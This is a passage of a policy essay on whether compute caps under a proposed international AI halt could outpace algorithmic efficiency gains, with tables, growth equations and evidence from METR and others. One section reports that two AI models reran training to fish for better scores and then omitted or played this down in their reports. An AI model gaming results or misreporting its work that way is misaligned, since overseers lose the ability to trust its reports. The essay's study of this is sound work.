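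| DeepSeek's expert balancing without a penalty | 2024 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| Multi-token prediction, original paper | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible even if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits, like American export controls on rival countries, are unlikely on their own to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

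Nine of the innovations took almost no compute, because they are faster ways to do the same mathematics and didn't require training a whole model. Some of them did need a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing one method of splitting a model across chips, for example, took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

By Barnett's figures, 24 of the 36 innovations each took less than 10²² FLOP in total, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no permission. All 36 took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's main limit on training, so that limit would not have prevented any of them, even if each innovation's developers had put all their compute into one run.

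Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers, so he misses failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. He also leaves out post-training and everything that closed companies kept secret. But researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments, so more innovations may be possible under a limit than he estimates.

Counting the innovations equally is a bigger problem. The seven that took more than 10²³ FLOP include DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design and compressed attention. A limit at GPT-2's level would have left half the list but removed the mixture-of-experts design, which gave V3 most of its saving over Llama 3.1.

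The compute for these experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028, not counting those that take almost no compute, will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Compute limits that would have done little in the past could then slow research considerably.

### What small experiments can miss

Gundlach and colleagues are more optimistic about limits on compute. They argue that a method that mainly helps large models may look unimpressive in a small test, so a shortage of compute makes it harder to discover as well as to use. Some methods could even make small models worse and large ones better.

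The two gains they consider most important give mixed evidence on whether small experiments are enough to find such improvements. The Transformer's experiments were tiny, but by their estimate it already needed about 77 times less compute than the older LSTM at 2017 compute levels, so its developers didn't need a huge run to notice the gain. DeepMind's finding about how to balance the amount of training text against model size took about 10²³ FLOP. The old and new advice give similar results for small models, so small experiments would probably have missed the difference.

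How companies use compute also suggests that larger experiments are useful. Epoch AI found that even MiniMax and Zhipu, which are short of chips, use more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would have little reason to do this if small tests were good enough. But a company may run larger experiments to get slightly more reliable results, so this doesn't prove that progress would stop without them.

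Barnett and Gundlach's team partly answer different questions. A researcher can invent a method with little compute but then need a large training run to find out how much it helps. A strict halt would make that second step difficult but leave plenty of room to improve small models and make software faster.

### A worked example

Suppose the leaders stop after a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, and everyone else may use at most 10²⁴ FLOP per run. To match the leaders' run, a developer under this cap must become 500 times as efficient as the leaders were when they stopped. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the catch-up formula gives a time of ln 500 / ln g years. The table also shows the time needed to match two smaller runs.

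| Yearly gain (g) | Years to match 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) | V4-Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The last column assumes that everyone starts with DeepSeek's efficiency. If efficiency then tripled every year, it would be two years before anyone under the cap could train a model as good as V4-Pro from scratch. Until then, most people would do better to download V4-Pro and improve it. In the first years, the cap would therefore have little effect on what ordinary developers could achieve, although it would keep them far from the leaders' level.

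Matching the 5 × 10²⁶ run would only give more people a capability that the leaders already had. Reaching superintelligence would take further progress, and nobody knows how much. If it took a hundred times the leaders' effective compute, leaders who kept growing theirs twelvefold a year, as in the earlier examples, would get there in 1.9 years. A developer under the cap, with efficiency tripling each year, would need 9.8 years. In this example, the halt would delay superintelligence by about eight years but wouldn't prevent it permanently.

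### Why progress would change speed

Efficiency would probably improve more slowly after the halt, though the table assumes the same rate as before. Researchers would lose access to ever larger training runs, and anyone who reached the old frontier would have no stronger models to learn from.

A standard economic equation for research shows how a fixed supply of compute could slow progress:

dA/dt = kA^(1−β)E^λ

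Here A is training efficiency, E is the compute available for experiments, and k and λ are positive constants. A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as methods get better. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, kE^λ/A^β. If E stays fixed while A rises, growth slows.

Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when experimental compute stops growing. At that rate, a 500-fold gain would have taken 5.7 years. With compute fixed, it takes 7.8 years if β is 0.1 and 39 years if β is 0.5. Nobody has measured β well enough to choose between these outcomes.

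Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast the length of tasks that AI can complete, using a model in which slower growth in compute also slows the improvement of algorithms. But the model assumes that AI could not keep improving its own software without more compute.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that each tenfold increase in training compute has accompanied a 5.4-fold gain in efficiency. If the growth in compute causes the efficiency gains, halting it would largely halt them too. But both have risen steadily over the same years, so past data can't show whether efficiency would keep improving if compute stopped growing.

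A halt could also redirect research. Barnett expects researchers with little compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models. Such progress would weaken a halt that relies on limiting compute. Overall, progress under a halt seems more likely to slow down than to speed up, unless AI takes over much of the research.

### Research done by AI

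Existing models could keep helping researchers during a halt, and they already help a lot. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). He assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, and says some of his colleagues disagree.

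In November 2026, METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If AI doubled the speed of research under a halt, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and matching the 5 × 10²⁶ run would take 2.8 years instead of 5.7.

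A developer under a cap probably would not get the same benefit. Anthropic's researchers had plenty of compute for testing their ideas. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company had more compute as well as more AI help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that compute could become a tighter constraint as AI removes other constraints.

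In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method on its own. They gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cut them off from the internet and asked for a new post-training technique. For comparison, they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-invented method in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced it.

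Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye estimated the figure at 15% after correcting for the extra time and excluding a trick that didn't count. Sol seemed to have adapted existing methods.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned it in its report, and Sol left it out of its report. A researcher would therefore have to check all of their results, which would take up some of the time that AI saves.

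Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to have learned the human method from their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, but neither model fully matched the original. This is only one test of one type of invention, but it suggests that the models of late 2026 were much better at assisting researchers than at replacing them. AISI's *Technical primer* similarly says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

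In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, human contributors made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. One of the improvements was Muon, the optimizer that DeepSeek later adopted for V4, so research on small models can help large ones. METR estimates that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed. METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

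AI is getting better at the more routine work of improving released models. The best score on PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can do this, rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 in about six months, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI has had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train the smaller Luna model without detailed instructions. During a halt, someone with a downloaded model and a few chips could use such an agent in place of a post-training team.

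Governments could order companies to stop closed models from doing AI research, but they couldn't do that for open models running on private hardware. *The Closing Window* therefore argues that a halt should begin before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters.

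### Can limits keep up with efficiency?

One position is that better efficiency makes limits on compute futile. Any fixed limit allows more capable models every year, and Barnett's study suggests that halting large training runs wouldn't stop the search for better methods. *The Closing Window*, also by Barnett, predicts that limits on compute will become unworkable if a single home graphics card can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

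The other position is that governments can keep tightening the limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if training efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors therefore have to either monitor many more chips than necessary from the start or add smaller clusters later.

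The next table shows how quickly MIRI's limits would have to fall to keep the permitted capabilities constant.

| Yearly gain | Years until the 10²⁴ FLOP cap falls to 10²² | Years until the 16-H100 limit falls to one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The draft's limits are deliberately cautious, so governments could wait a while before tightening them. But each reduction would need political support and would affect more universities, small companies and hobbyists, most of whom pose no danger. The head of the draft's technical body could lower a limit immediately if there was a security risk, but only for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China could block the reduction.

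Developers might also get around limits on cluster size by training one model on many small clusters connected over the internet. In March 2026, Import AI reported on a distributed run that produced a 72-billion-parameter model. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but *The Closing Window* warns that skilled groups might evade such checks.

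Because the limits can't be tightened forever, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Their draft covers distributed training, better AI chips, and work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited parts. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues think countries could enforce the restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

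They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Restrictions would stop useful work on making AI cheaper, and a government could abuse the power to monitor researchers. A secret state programme would also be hard to rule out, since countries may not let foreign inspectors into military laboratories. But without some slowdown in research, Scher and colleagues' goal of a halt lasting decades looks unrealistic. Even if training efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, their limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to a single H100 in less than seven years.

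A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could still work for a halt of a few years. If efficiency triples each year, the cap would keep new models below the leaders' old level for more than five years, even if efficiency research continued freely. Efficiency gains therefore limit how long controls on compute can work, and that time is much shorter if AI learns to do the research itself.
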